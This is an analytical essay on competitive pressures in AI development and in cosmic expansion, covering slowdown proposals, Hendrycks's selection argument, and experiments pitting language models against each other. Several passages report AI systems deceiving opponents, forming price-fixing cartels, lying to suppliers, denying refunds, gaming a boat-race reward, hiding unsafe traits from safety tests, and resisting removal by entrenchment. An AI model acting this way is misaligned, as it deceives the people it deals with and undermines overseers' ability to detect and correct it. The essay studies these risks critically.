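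A reputation for caution evidently has not stopped Anthropic's sales from growing quickly. In December 2025 its revenue was on track to reach $10 billion a year, more than ten times its 2024 figure, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that the annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This does not mean that the reputation caused the growth. The newsletter also mentions a very successful programming product, and more than twice as much revenue as OpenAI for every dollar spent on computing. The growth spans the months before and after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so we cannot infer from it which policy customers preferred, or whether they noticed the change.

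### Proposals to slow down together

The race model also explains why developers might want a binding agreement. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity 1, each team wins half the time and has a 50% chance of success when it wins, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took complete precautions, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.5. Both would prefer this, but either could then do better by cutting a few precautions while the other kept its word.

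On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He linked this goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

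His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

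Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without waiting for anyone else. The race model gives a reason to care what evaluators disclose. Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but the other developers can use information about its precautions to check whether it is keeping an agreement.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier" and that his company would also admit such evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a body that would test models before release, Business Standard reports. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from some misuse, but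 companies would still race to develop more capable systems.

Neither Mark Zuckerberg of Meta nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supported a general slowdown, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). Zuckerberg argues that a company can be careful without an agreement, and ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported in September that he had pointed to Meta's own delay as an example. His argument holds only if a company can wait without losing its place.

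The American government was hostile to a slowdown. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Both men treated a rival's success as close to the worst possible outcome, which in the race model means high enmity. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described as voluntary.

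Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and asked for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). UA.News reports that a few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

### Few developers, shared dangers and customers

Selection has very few AI developers to act on. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. With so few competitors, one executive's decision may matter more than any general advantage of recklessness. If the first powerful AI gives its owner a lasting lead, the contest will happen only once, and luck or an early start could decide it.

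Caution is also much less fixed in a company than a trait is in an animal lineage. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February and delayed a major training run in November, under the same chief executive. Companies respond to rivals, incidents and public pressure, and they can change course within weeks. This makes bad practices easier both to spread and to reverse.

A disaster could affect everyone, whereas a conqueror tries to keep the damage on its victim's side. How this changes the incentives depends on who bears the loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* analyses a game in which two developers who always work safely expect 59 points each. If one of them is careless instead, it expects 121.6 points as long as nothing goes wrong, and the safe one gets 5.4. Two careless developers expect 68 each, again if nothing goes wrong. A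 careless developer loses everything with a probability that the game's designers can vary:

- Below about 51.5%, each does better by being careless, whatever the other does.
- Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each does best by copying the other, so both mutual safety and mutual carelessness are stable.
- Above 92.1%, each does better by working safely, whatever the other does.

At 50%, two safe developers can expect 59 points each, and two careless ones 34. But one of the safe developers could raise its own expected score to 60.8 by becoming careless. In the experiment, falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe options, which fits the worry that a developer may take its greatest risks when it is losing.

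In this game, a disaster does not harm the safe developer. If it hit both developers, the safe one would lose its 5.4 points too, so its own caution would protect it much less. But it would have more reason to help its rival avoid mistakes, for example by publishing its safety research. A country at war would hardly help its enemy in this way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race with this kind of shared danger, to which every firm's research adds. It also assumes that a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for some time after it develops them, which would give the firm time to break an agreement before anyone noticed.

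Customers can reward caution directly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development over many rounds, with teams sharing the market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team may be found out, and then nobody uses its products that round. Suppose there are two teams, working unsafely doubles a team's speed, and precautions cost a tenth of the market's total value. Against a safe rival, an unsafe team gets two thirds of the market if it isn't found out. If it worked safely, it would get half the market minus the cost of precautions, or 40% of the total. Counting only these sales, working unsafely earns less than working safely once the chance of discovery exceeds 40% per round.

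A developer's lack of caution may well go undiscovered. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Customers are also likely to punish faults that affect them, such as an AI that lies about its work, more reliably than a small risk of catastrophe that falls mostly on other people.

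Amodei thinks competition for staff can help as well. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. If he is right about the practices, spreading them would not make up for the extra speed.

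### Governments that can bind every developer

Companies, unlike civilisations, are subject to governments that can change the rules for all of them. In the race model, if every team has to take the same precautions, the most capable team wins and a developer loses nothing by being careful. Bostrom wanted a singleton to change which traits bring success, but a national government can already do this for the companies on its territory.

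Amodei argues for legislation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Under his November proposal, developers would have to assess risks before training a new model, undergo independent tests and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI systems could improve their successors and control the pace of AI development as a whole. According to Mathur, regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its commercial release. If the law covered only releases, developers would still be free to race in private.

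A law could also permit cooperation that is now legally risky. Competitors that agree to slow product development may break antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition among themselves. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises AI companies on this risk, and Amodei wants the government to exempt safety agreements.

The same rules could protect the companies that ask for them. The American Conservative argues that they would create a cartel, because only large, established firms could afford to comply. Anthropic's June proposal partly answers this by exempting small newcomers, though not a challenger close to the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and also have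 over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators may also lack independence. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Such a contract gives the evaluator a reason to keep its client happy.

No government can bind developers in every country. In a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, whether two rivals pause depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control, and their uncertainty about whether the technology will work. Both may prefer to pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. In the last case, the model suggests that a greater fear of catastrophe would stop the laggard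 from racing, but having fewer chips would not. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and also to seek its cooperation on safety. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, which suggests that doing both may be difficult.

Even governments willing to slow AI development would need a way to check each other. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count, but an outsider cannot tell whether a data centre is training a more powerful AI or serving ordinary customers. Rival states would probably have to let each other's inspectors into some of their most closely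 guarded facilities to enforce a limit on the speed of AI development.

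## Whether competition favours ruthless AI agents

AI systems compete with one another too, because businesses, armies and private users choose among them and copy whatever works. If the systems most willing to lie and do harm win, ruthlessness could spread even if every developer disliked it. This worry dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*.

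### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, turned this worry into a detailed argument. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AIs will meet all the conditions for natural selection:

- Variation: many AIs exist side by side, and users give them different goals and different limits.
- Retention: new AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers modify them, train on their output or reuse their designs and training data.
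- Unequal spread: some AIs attract more users and imitators than others.

He then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also cheat when cheating is safe, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. Similarly, an AI that is easy to switch off is less likely to survive than one so deeply embedded in a business that removing it would be a nuisance.

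Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI's motives. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. AIs that are selfish in this sense are almost bound to spread, since useful machines replace workers, but it doesn't follow that the successful ones will be ruthless.

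The example of the two companies also leaves out that customers may avoid an agent they know is willing to cheat, so having that option can reduce its earnings. Suppose each agent could handle 100 contracts worth 1 unit each, and cheating on ten of them would earn 2 more units each. The agent willing to cheat would earn 120 units and the honest one 100. But if more than one client in six avoided the cheat, it would earn less than the honest agent.

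The speed of selection also matters. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. By the earlier calculation, a lineage with an advantage of 0.1% per generation needs about 4,600 generations to grow from 1% of the total to half. That takes about six months if each generation lasts an hour. If people have to develop each generation and need six months each time, it takes 2,300 years.

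Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that its makers could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. They did give up a safety property for performance, but the loss of transparency was a side effect of choosing more capable systems, so the example is weak evidence about whether buyers favour deceit.

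### Who controls the copying

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Few employers want ruthless assistants. He also suggested that people could use contracts to make AIs work in their interest, as they do with other people, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. This could work as long as people can judge the results and still control something the AIs want or need.

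Boudry and Friederich develop the first of these objections by comparing AI with domestic animals. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. This meets the formal conditions for natural selection, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks shows that AIs meet these conditions, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody decides what reproduces. So far, people decide which AIs to develop and release.

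Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction. Breeders can also get traits they did not want. Hendrycks describes an AI whose developers wanted it to win a boat race and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored more than AIs that followed the course.

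An intelligent AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with this motive must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that under gradual selection, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. Their reply works against deliberate scheming, but an AI can learn to deceive without any hidden motive. If users reward answers that sound right, it can learn to tell them what they want to hear.

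The comparison with dogs has another weakness. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders have selected animals for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may weaken human control over how AIs reproduce. For example, a more capable AI may be better at passing its safety tests even if it is unsafe.

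Cowen asked for a formal model, and even a very simple one shows how much depends on detection. Suppose ruthless agents spread 1 + s times as fast as honest ones, but developers find and withdraw a share q of them in each generation. Ruthless agents become more common only if

(1 + s) × (1 − q) > 1

If ruthless agents have a 10% advantage, developers have to catch about 9% of them per generation to hold their share steady. If developers catch 20%, ruthless agents fall from 1% of all agents to less than 0.1% within 19 generations. If they catch only 5%, ruthless agents grow from 1% to half after about 104 generations. Nobody knows the real values, and the share that developers catch could fall as AIs become more capable.

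Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if people lost control of how AIs are copied, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money would face the kind of selection Hendrycks fears. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports their view that such systems could become dangerous long before they reach human-level intelligence. He also notes that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

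Even then, selection might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent AIs could plan their own development, deciding which traits to keep or remove. The traits that survived would then depend on what those AIs wanted.

### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that humans would benefit from it. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer, and very capable AIs might need almost nothing from humans. Selection for helping relatives would lead AIs to favour one another, since they have far more in common with each other than with humans. Competition between groups could have the same effect, as it did in Choi and Bowles's simulation, where it favoured parochial altruism. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had cooperated with one another while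 attacking the company Hugging Face in July, but the incident did not test whether selection favours such cooperation.

Beren Millidge is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks competition produced goodness in human evolution, though it does not always do so. He regards cooperation as a fairly common outcome, but accepts that it may exclude humans and that we might not call the resulting values good. A critic replied that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent. Vallstrom's argument for cooperation has the same limit, because it depends on partners who need each other.

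### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested what happens when language models compete and the successful ones multiply. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

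They ran seven tournaments, each only once. Six began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten simple programs, a Gemini model from Google and a model from OpenAI. The simple programs included tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats its opponent's last move. Every agent played every other, and then the number of copies of each type changed:

new copies = old copies × (the type's average score ÷ the average for all types)²

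The researchers rounded the results, kept the total constant and repeated the process until they had played five phases. Squaring strengthens selection, so a type that scores 20% above average has 44% more copies in the next phase, before rounding.

The tournaments differed mainly in the chance, p, that a match would end after each round. Ignoring the limit of 30 rounds, a match lasts 1 ÷ p rounds on average. Against an opponent that stops cooperating for good after one betrayal, a player that always cooperates earns an average of 3 ÷ p points, while one that always defects earns 5 + (1 ÷ p − 1). Cooperating is better if p is below 50%. At 10%, for example, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, but at 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

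| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate | Gemini copies, start to end | OpenAI copies, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, p = 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Older models, p = 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Newer models, p = 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Newer models, p = 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Newer models, p = 75% | 2% | 96% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |
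| Newer models, p = 10%, with a random player returning each phase | 84% | 87% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 |
| Mostly language models, p = 10% | 93% | 96% | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3 |

The ruthless agent won decisively only when players were unlikely to meet again. With a 75% chance of stopping after each round, Gemini defected almost every time and took over two thirds of the population. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit for tat that begins by defecting. Once defectors have taken over, they earn about 1 point per round from each other, while cooperators would earn 3.

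Punishment reduced the gains from defecting in longer matches. At 10%, the newer Gemini averaged 38 points a match against a fairly forgiving program but only 22 against the one that never forgave a betrayal. However, cooperating often did not ensure success, and how an agent responded to betrayal evidently mattered too. In the last tournament, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's model both cooperated about 96% of the time, yet Claude grew from four copies to five while OpenAI's fell to three.

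Four rounds of copying could also be too few to reveal slow changes. Each type started with only two copies, and generally had to score about 12% above average before rounding gave it a third. The unchanged numbers in the fourth tournament therefore do not show that cooperation and defection were equally successful. A smaller advantage might have decided the result over hundreds of generations. The "newer" models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also much weaker than today's best systems.

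### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave language models a richer setting with more room for deceit. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games in all. Each turn, both sides predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme.

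| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Share of announcements that matched actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72–75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 72–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% |

Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level it usually went further than it had announced. By deceiving selectively, it won every game it played against the other models when there was no deadline. Gemini deceived its opponents at every level of crisis, earned the worst reputation and lost the most games. A ruthless player can therefore do better by keeping its word most of the time.

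Repeated contact favoured restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in these games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it exploited its reputation for restraint. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn, when its opponent could no longer respond. An accident turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed to the change in behaviour.

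None of the models made even a small concession, and all of them used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. But every game produced a winner, even when it ended in nuclear war, so the self-destruction filter was never applied to the winners. The results can show which strategies beat an opponent in the simulation, but not which would leave a country worth governing.

### Competing vending machines

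The company Andon Labs tests AI agents in a simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The agent's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed in the Arena version in early 2026.

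In a later contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. All three paid $1.50 a bottle. If every customer chose the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents per customer, compared with about 22 cents if all three charged $2.15 and split the customers equally.

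But Opus 5 finished first, ahead of Sol, with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers about offers from their competitors. Some of this conduct would be less harmful than it sounds, since breaking a price-fixing agreement benefits customers, but that does not excuse lying to suppliers or ignoring customers owed a refund.

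An earlier contest had the opposite result. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs, said GPT-5.5 won with honest tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, so he has an interest in this account. But Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work, also says misconduct did not produce better outcomes.

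These contests cannot show whether dishonesty helps, because the competitors also differed in skill. Opus 5 might have won without lying, and Opus 4.7 might have done even worse if it had been honest. A better test would be to enter the same model twice, once with permission to deceive and once without, and repeat the contest many times.

### From winning to spreading

Selection requires winners to leave more copies than losers, and only Payne and Alloui-Cros included this step. Their rule automatically copied agents in proportion to the square of their relative score. Real buyers may care about things other than the score. According to Retail Systems, a co-founder of Andon Labs concluded from the Opus 5 contest that even the most advanced models need human supervision when they run a business. A company that learns of 11 broken agreements may decide not to use the winner.

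Some evidence suggests that strategic habits persist from one generation of models to the next. Payne found striking parallels between the models in his simulated nuclear crises and their predecessors in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments. That fits Hendrycks's condition of retention, although each developer may simply have reused similar training methods. The same habits did not succeed everywhere, however. Gemini was the least cooperative language model in the tournaments and the least reliable in the crises. It took over one tournament but had the worst record in the crises.

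Developers could also spread ruthlessness by accident. If they trained a model to maximise profit in a simulated market, and lying to suppliers increased profit, the training would reward lying just as the boat race rewarded going in circles. The next version would lie more often even if no customer had preferred a dishonest agent. To prevent this, the developers would have to notice the lies and penalise them without teaching the model to hide them better.

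Hendrycks proposes several safeguards, including better training goals, internal checks that work like a conscience, and institutions that let cooperative AIs band together against those that exploit others. He considers all of them flawed and recommends combining them. Several imperfect checks can achieve a lot together if they fail independently. For example, three tests that each miss half of all ruthless agents would together miss one in eight, but they would still miss half if the same trick worked on all three.

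## What character to expect of an expanding intelligence

Competition between civilisations, like competition between AI agents, rewards different traits at different stages. What we should expect an expanding intelligence to be like therefore depends on which intelligences we have in mind. Four groups are easy to confuse:

- all civilisations that ever arise, including those that die young or never leave home;
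- those that expand to other stars;
- expanding civilisations weighted by territory, so that one with a million galaxies counts a million times as much as one with a single galaxy;
- those that humanity or its descendants would meet.

The self-destruction filter may make expanding civilisations more peaceful than civilisations in general. Among those that expand, the warlike ones may then gain more than their share of territory through speed and conquest. Which kind we would meet also depends on how contact happens. A radio search will tend to find civilisations that broadcast for a long time, while a visitor has to come from one that travels.

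### Combining the filters as odds

The answers can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Odds of 1:5 mean one warlike civilisation for every five peaceful ones, and each filter multiplies the odds by some factor.

| Group | Assumption | Warlike to peaceful | Warlike share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilisations | Both kinds are equally common | 1:1 | 50% |
| Those that expand | 10% of the warlike and 50% of the peaceful survive, and all survivors expand | 1:5 | 17% |
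| Weighted by territory, before any wars | A warlike civilisation settles three times as much | 3:5 | 38% |
| Weighted by territory, after wars | Conquest doubles the ratio | 6:5 | 55% |
| Those we would meet | For the same territory, the warlike are twice as likely to contact us | 12:5 | 71% |

In this example, peaceful expanders outnumber warlike ones five to one, yet the warlike end up with more than half of the territory. This assumes that conquest doubles the ratio of warlike to peaceful territory, which requires the warlike to take about 27% of what the peaceful civilisations held. If both kinds are equally likely to contact us, the odds of meeting a warlike one are 6:5, but that assumption could easily be wrong. If warlike civilisations hide and are only half as likely to contact us, the odds fall to 3:5.

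The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result, measured by territory after any wars. The survival rates in the last two rows come from the earlier example of the self-destruction filter.

| Changed assumption | Warlike to peaceful | Warlike share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6:5 | 55% |
| Only one civilisation in eleven starts out warlike | 6:50 | 11% |
| The warlike settle no more than the peaceful | 2:5 | 29% |
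| Conquest gains nothing | 3:5 | 38% |
| Interstellar settlement begins 300 years after the first weapons able to destroy a civilisation | about 4.6:1 | 82% |
| It begins 10,000 years after them | about 1:1,350 | 0.07% |

Removing the advantage in settlement or in war makes a moderate difference. The length of the wait matters most in this example, because it decides whether the warlike hold most of the territory or almost none. This would change if conquest could multiply the ratio by much more than two. A single warlike civilisation able to overrun every neighbour could make up for a very severe filter, but not if defenders have the advantage.

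### "Grabby" and "aggressive" expanders

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, one of the best-known models of cosmic expansion, Olson (2014) uses "aggressive" to mean fast rather than violent. He compares the spread of these civilisations to a phase transition, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random places and grow until they fill all of space. No civilisation conquers another in his model, because he assumes that every expanding civilisation has reached the limits of technology and that none can retake what another holds. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), another of the best-known models, uses the milder word "ambitious" for such life and treats control of resources as a means to other goals.

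As *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out, Olson's framework can include several competing strategies. If they differ only in speed and in how often they arise, then

share of territory ∝ rate of appearance × speed³

In one of his examples, fast civilisations expand at 50% of the speed of light and slow ones at 1%, but the slow ones are 100,000 times as common. The fast ones' speed gives them an advantage of 50³, or 125,000. If settlers needed no time to develop new territory, the fast civilisations would take about 56% of it, despite being only one in 100,000 of those that expand.

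The same formula limits how much a warlike civilisation can gain from speed. To settle three times as much territory as a peaceful one, it has to expand about 44% faster, which is impossible if the peaceful one already expands at more than 69% of the speed of light. If peaceful civilisations expand at 90% of light speed, no rival can get more than about 1.4 times as much territory by being faster.

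An early start matters far more. In Olson's standard scenario, a very early civilisation can expect to capture several hundred times as much space as one that appears today. Unless warlike civilisations tend to arise much earlier or later than peaceful ones, luck will mostly determine which civilisations hold the largest territories.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. They argue that behaviour which helps colonists spread will become more common whatever the colonists' motives. Their model does not specify what happens when two grabby civilisations meet. They write only that the two "might fight over volumes, or maintain peaceful borders".

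Hanson and colleagues' evidence for expanding civilisations is that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. If advanced life has to pass through n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If n is 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many small stars will outlast the Sun by a very long time, so most advanced life would appear far in the future if nothing prevented it. Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations will prevent it by filling the universe first. Any life that finds itself in empty space therefore has to appear before that happens, as we did.

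Planets around small stars may be less habitable than this argument requires, though Hanson and colleagues reply that these planets would have to be almost entirely unsuitable to remove the puzzle. In any case, peaceful settlers would impose the same deadline as conquerors, so we can't infer from our early arrival which to expect.

According to the project's website, *Grabby Aliens*, grabby civilisations appear about once per million galaxies, expand at more than half the speed of light, and could meet our descendants in roughly a billion years. All other civilisations count as quiet. We should expect another quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. A quiet civilisation need not be peaceful, since a species that destroys itself in a nuclear war also counts as quiet.

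### Earth's survival as evidence

Millidge suggests that Earth's survival is evidence against hostile neighbours. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed.

Imagine two possible universes that seem equally likely at first. In one, hostile machines have destroyed nine out of ten planets that would have produced observers like us, and in the other they have destroyed none. All observers in either universe live on surviving planets, so on one view their survival is not evidence of which universe they are in. The self-indication assumption instead favours universes that contain more observers like oneself. The safe universe contains ten times as many, so under this assumption the odds are ten to one that we live in it.

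We also see no sign of expansion elsewhere. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, infer that we are unlikely to encounter a civilisation that grows exponentially, because we would probably have detected it by now. This works well for slow expanders but badly for fast ones. Consider all the expansions that began near enough for their light to have reached us. If we ignore the stretching of space, the share that we could see before they arrived is

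1 − (speed of expansion ÷ speed of light)³

If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, about 88% of those close enough to see would not have reached us yet. The share falls to 27% at 90% of the speed of light, and to 3% at 99%. Nearly all the fastest expanders close enough to see would therefore already be here, and we would probably not exist. Hanson and colleagues write that "they would be here now instead of us".

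A long delay before settlers visibly change their territory makes an empty sky even less informative. In one of Olson's scenarios, ships travel at 94% of the speed of light and settlers take 800 million years to transform each region. By now, civilisations have filled 98.8% of the universe, but observers in only 2.5% of the remaining space can see any sign of them. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) likewise finds that aggressive expanders could be absent, or present but unobservable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might expand without giving off enough waste heat for us to notice.

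Earth's survival and the empty sky are therefore mainly evidence about expansion, and they count mostly against slow, conspicuous expanders. A peaceful civilisation that had settled Earth before humans evolved would have prevented us from existing, just as a hostile one would have. The evidence also doesn't rule out the attackers mentioned earlier, who wait until a living planet becomes dangerous.

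### Safety and information

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane argues that any advanced civilisation would watch and wait in this way. Whatever its goals, it needs to survive and to have resources. Lane thinks it would get its materials and energy close to home, because carrying them between stars would take more effort than producing them locally. But information can be copied and sent over long distances with little energy, and another living planet might offer new biology, art and inventions. The inventor of Velcro got the idea from hooked seeds that stuck to his socks, and a civilisation from a planet without such seeds might never have thought of it.

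Such a civilisation would hide its home and spy on everyone else. Lane describes one strategy in which it sends out probes that advance at 1% of the speed of light, including the time they take to copy themselves. They could cover the galaxy's disc in about 5 million years if they started near its centre. Each would watch the planets within 100 light years and send further probes to the promising ones. Those probes would study a young civilisation while it was harmless, and destroy it once the danger outweighed the value of what they could still learn.

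This civilisation would be warlike, because it attacks to gain security, but not expansionist. Lane thinks colonies would make it easier to find and could turn into rivals. Against Hanson and colleagues, he argues that a home world would not support large-scale colonisation unless it expected to benefit. However, Olson estimates that expansion would require only a single self-copying probe, which a small group could provide without the home world's support. Later colonies could also found more colonies without asking permission, and one such lineage might eventually hold more territory than every civilisation that stayed hidden.

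Lane's conclusions about violence depend heavily on the dark forest argument, so they share its weaknesses, such as the danger of retaliation. Lane also expects watchers to be near Earth already, and explains the lack of decisive evidence by their skill at deception. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because we would expect to find no decisive evidence whether or not they were there. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years and is now developing powerful AI, so any watchers evidently did not consider the weapons reason enough to attack.

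### Whether the founders would be alike

Competition might narrow the range of characters long before any civilisation leaves its home planet. Most expanding civilisations will descend from the kind of life that produces civilisations soonest and most often, which is probably life based on carbon and water. On each planet, one intelligent species is likely to become dominant before others can evolve. Some of its societies will then develop technology faster than the rest, and within those societies a few organisations and individuals may shape the first superhuman AI. If similar traits help win these contests everywhere, those who shape a civilisation's future may resemble their counterparts on other planets far more than two randomly chosen aliens would resemble each other.

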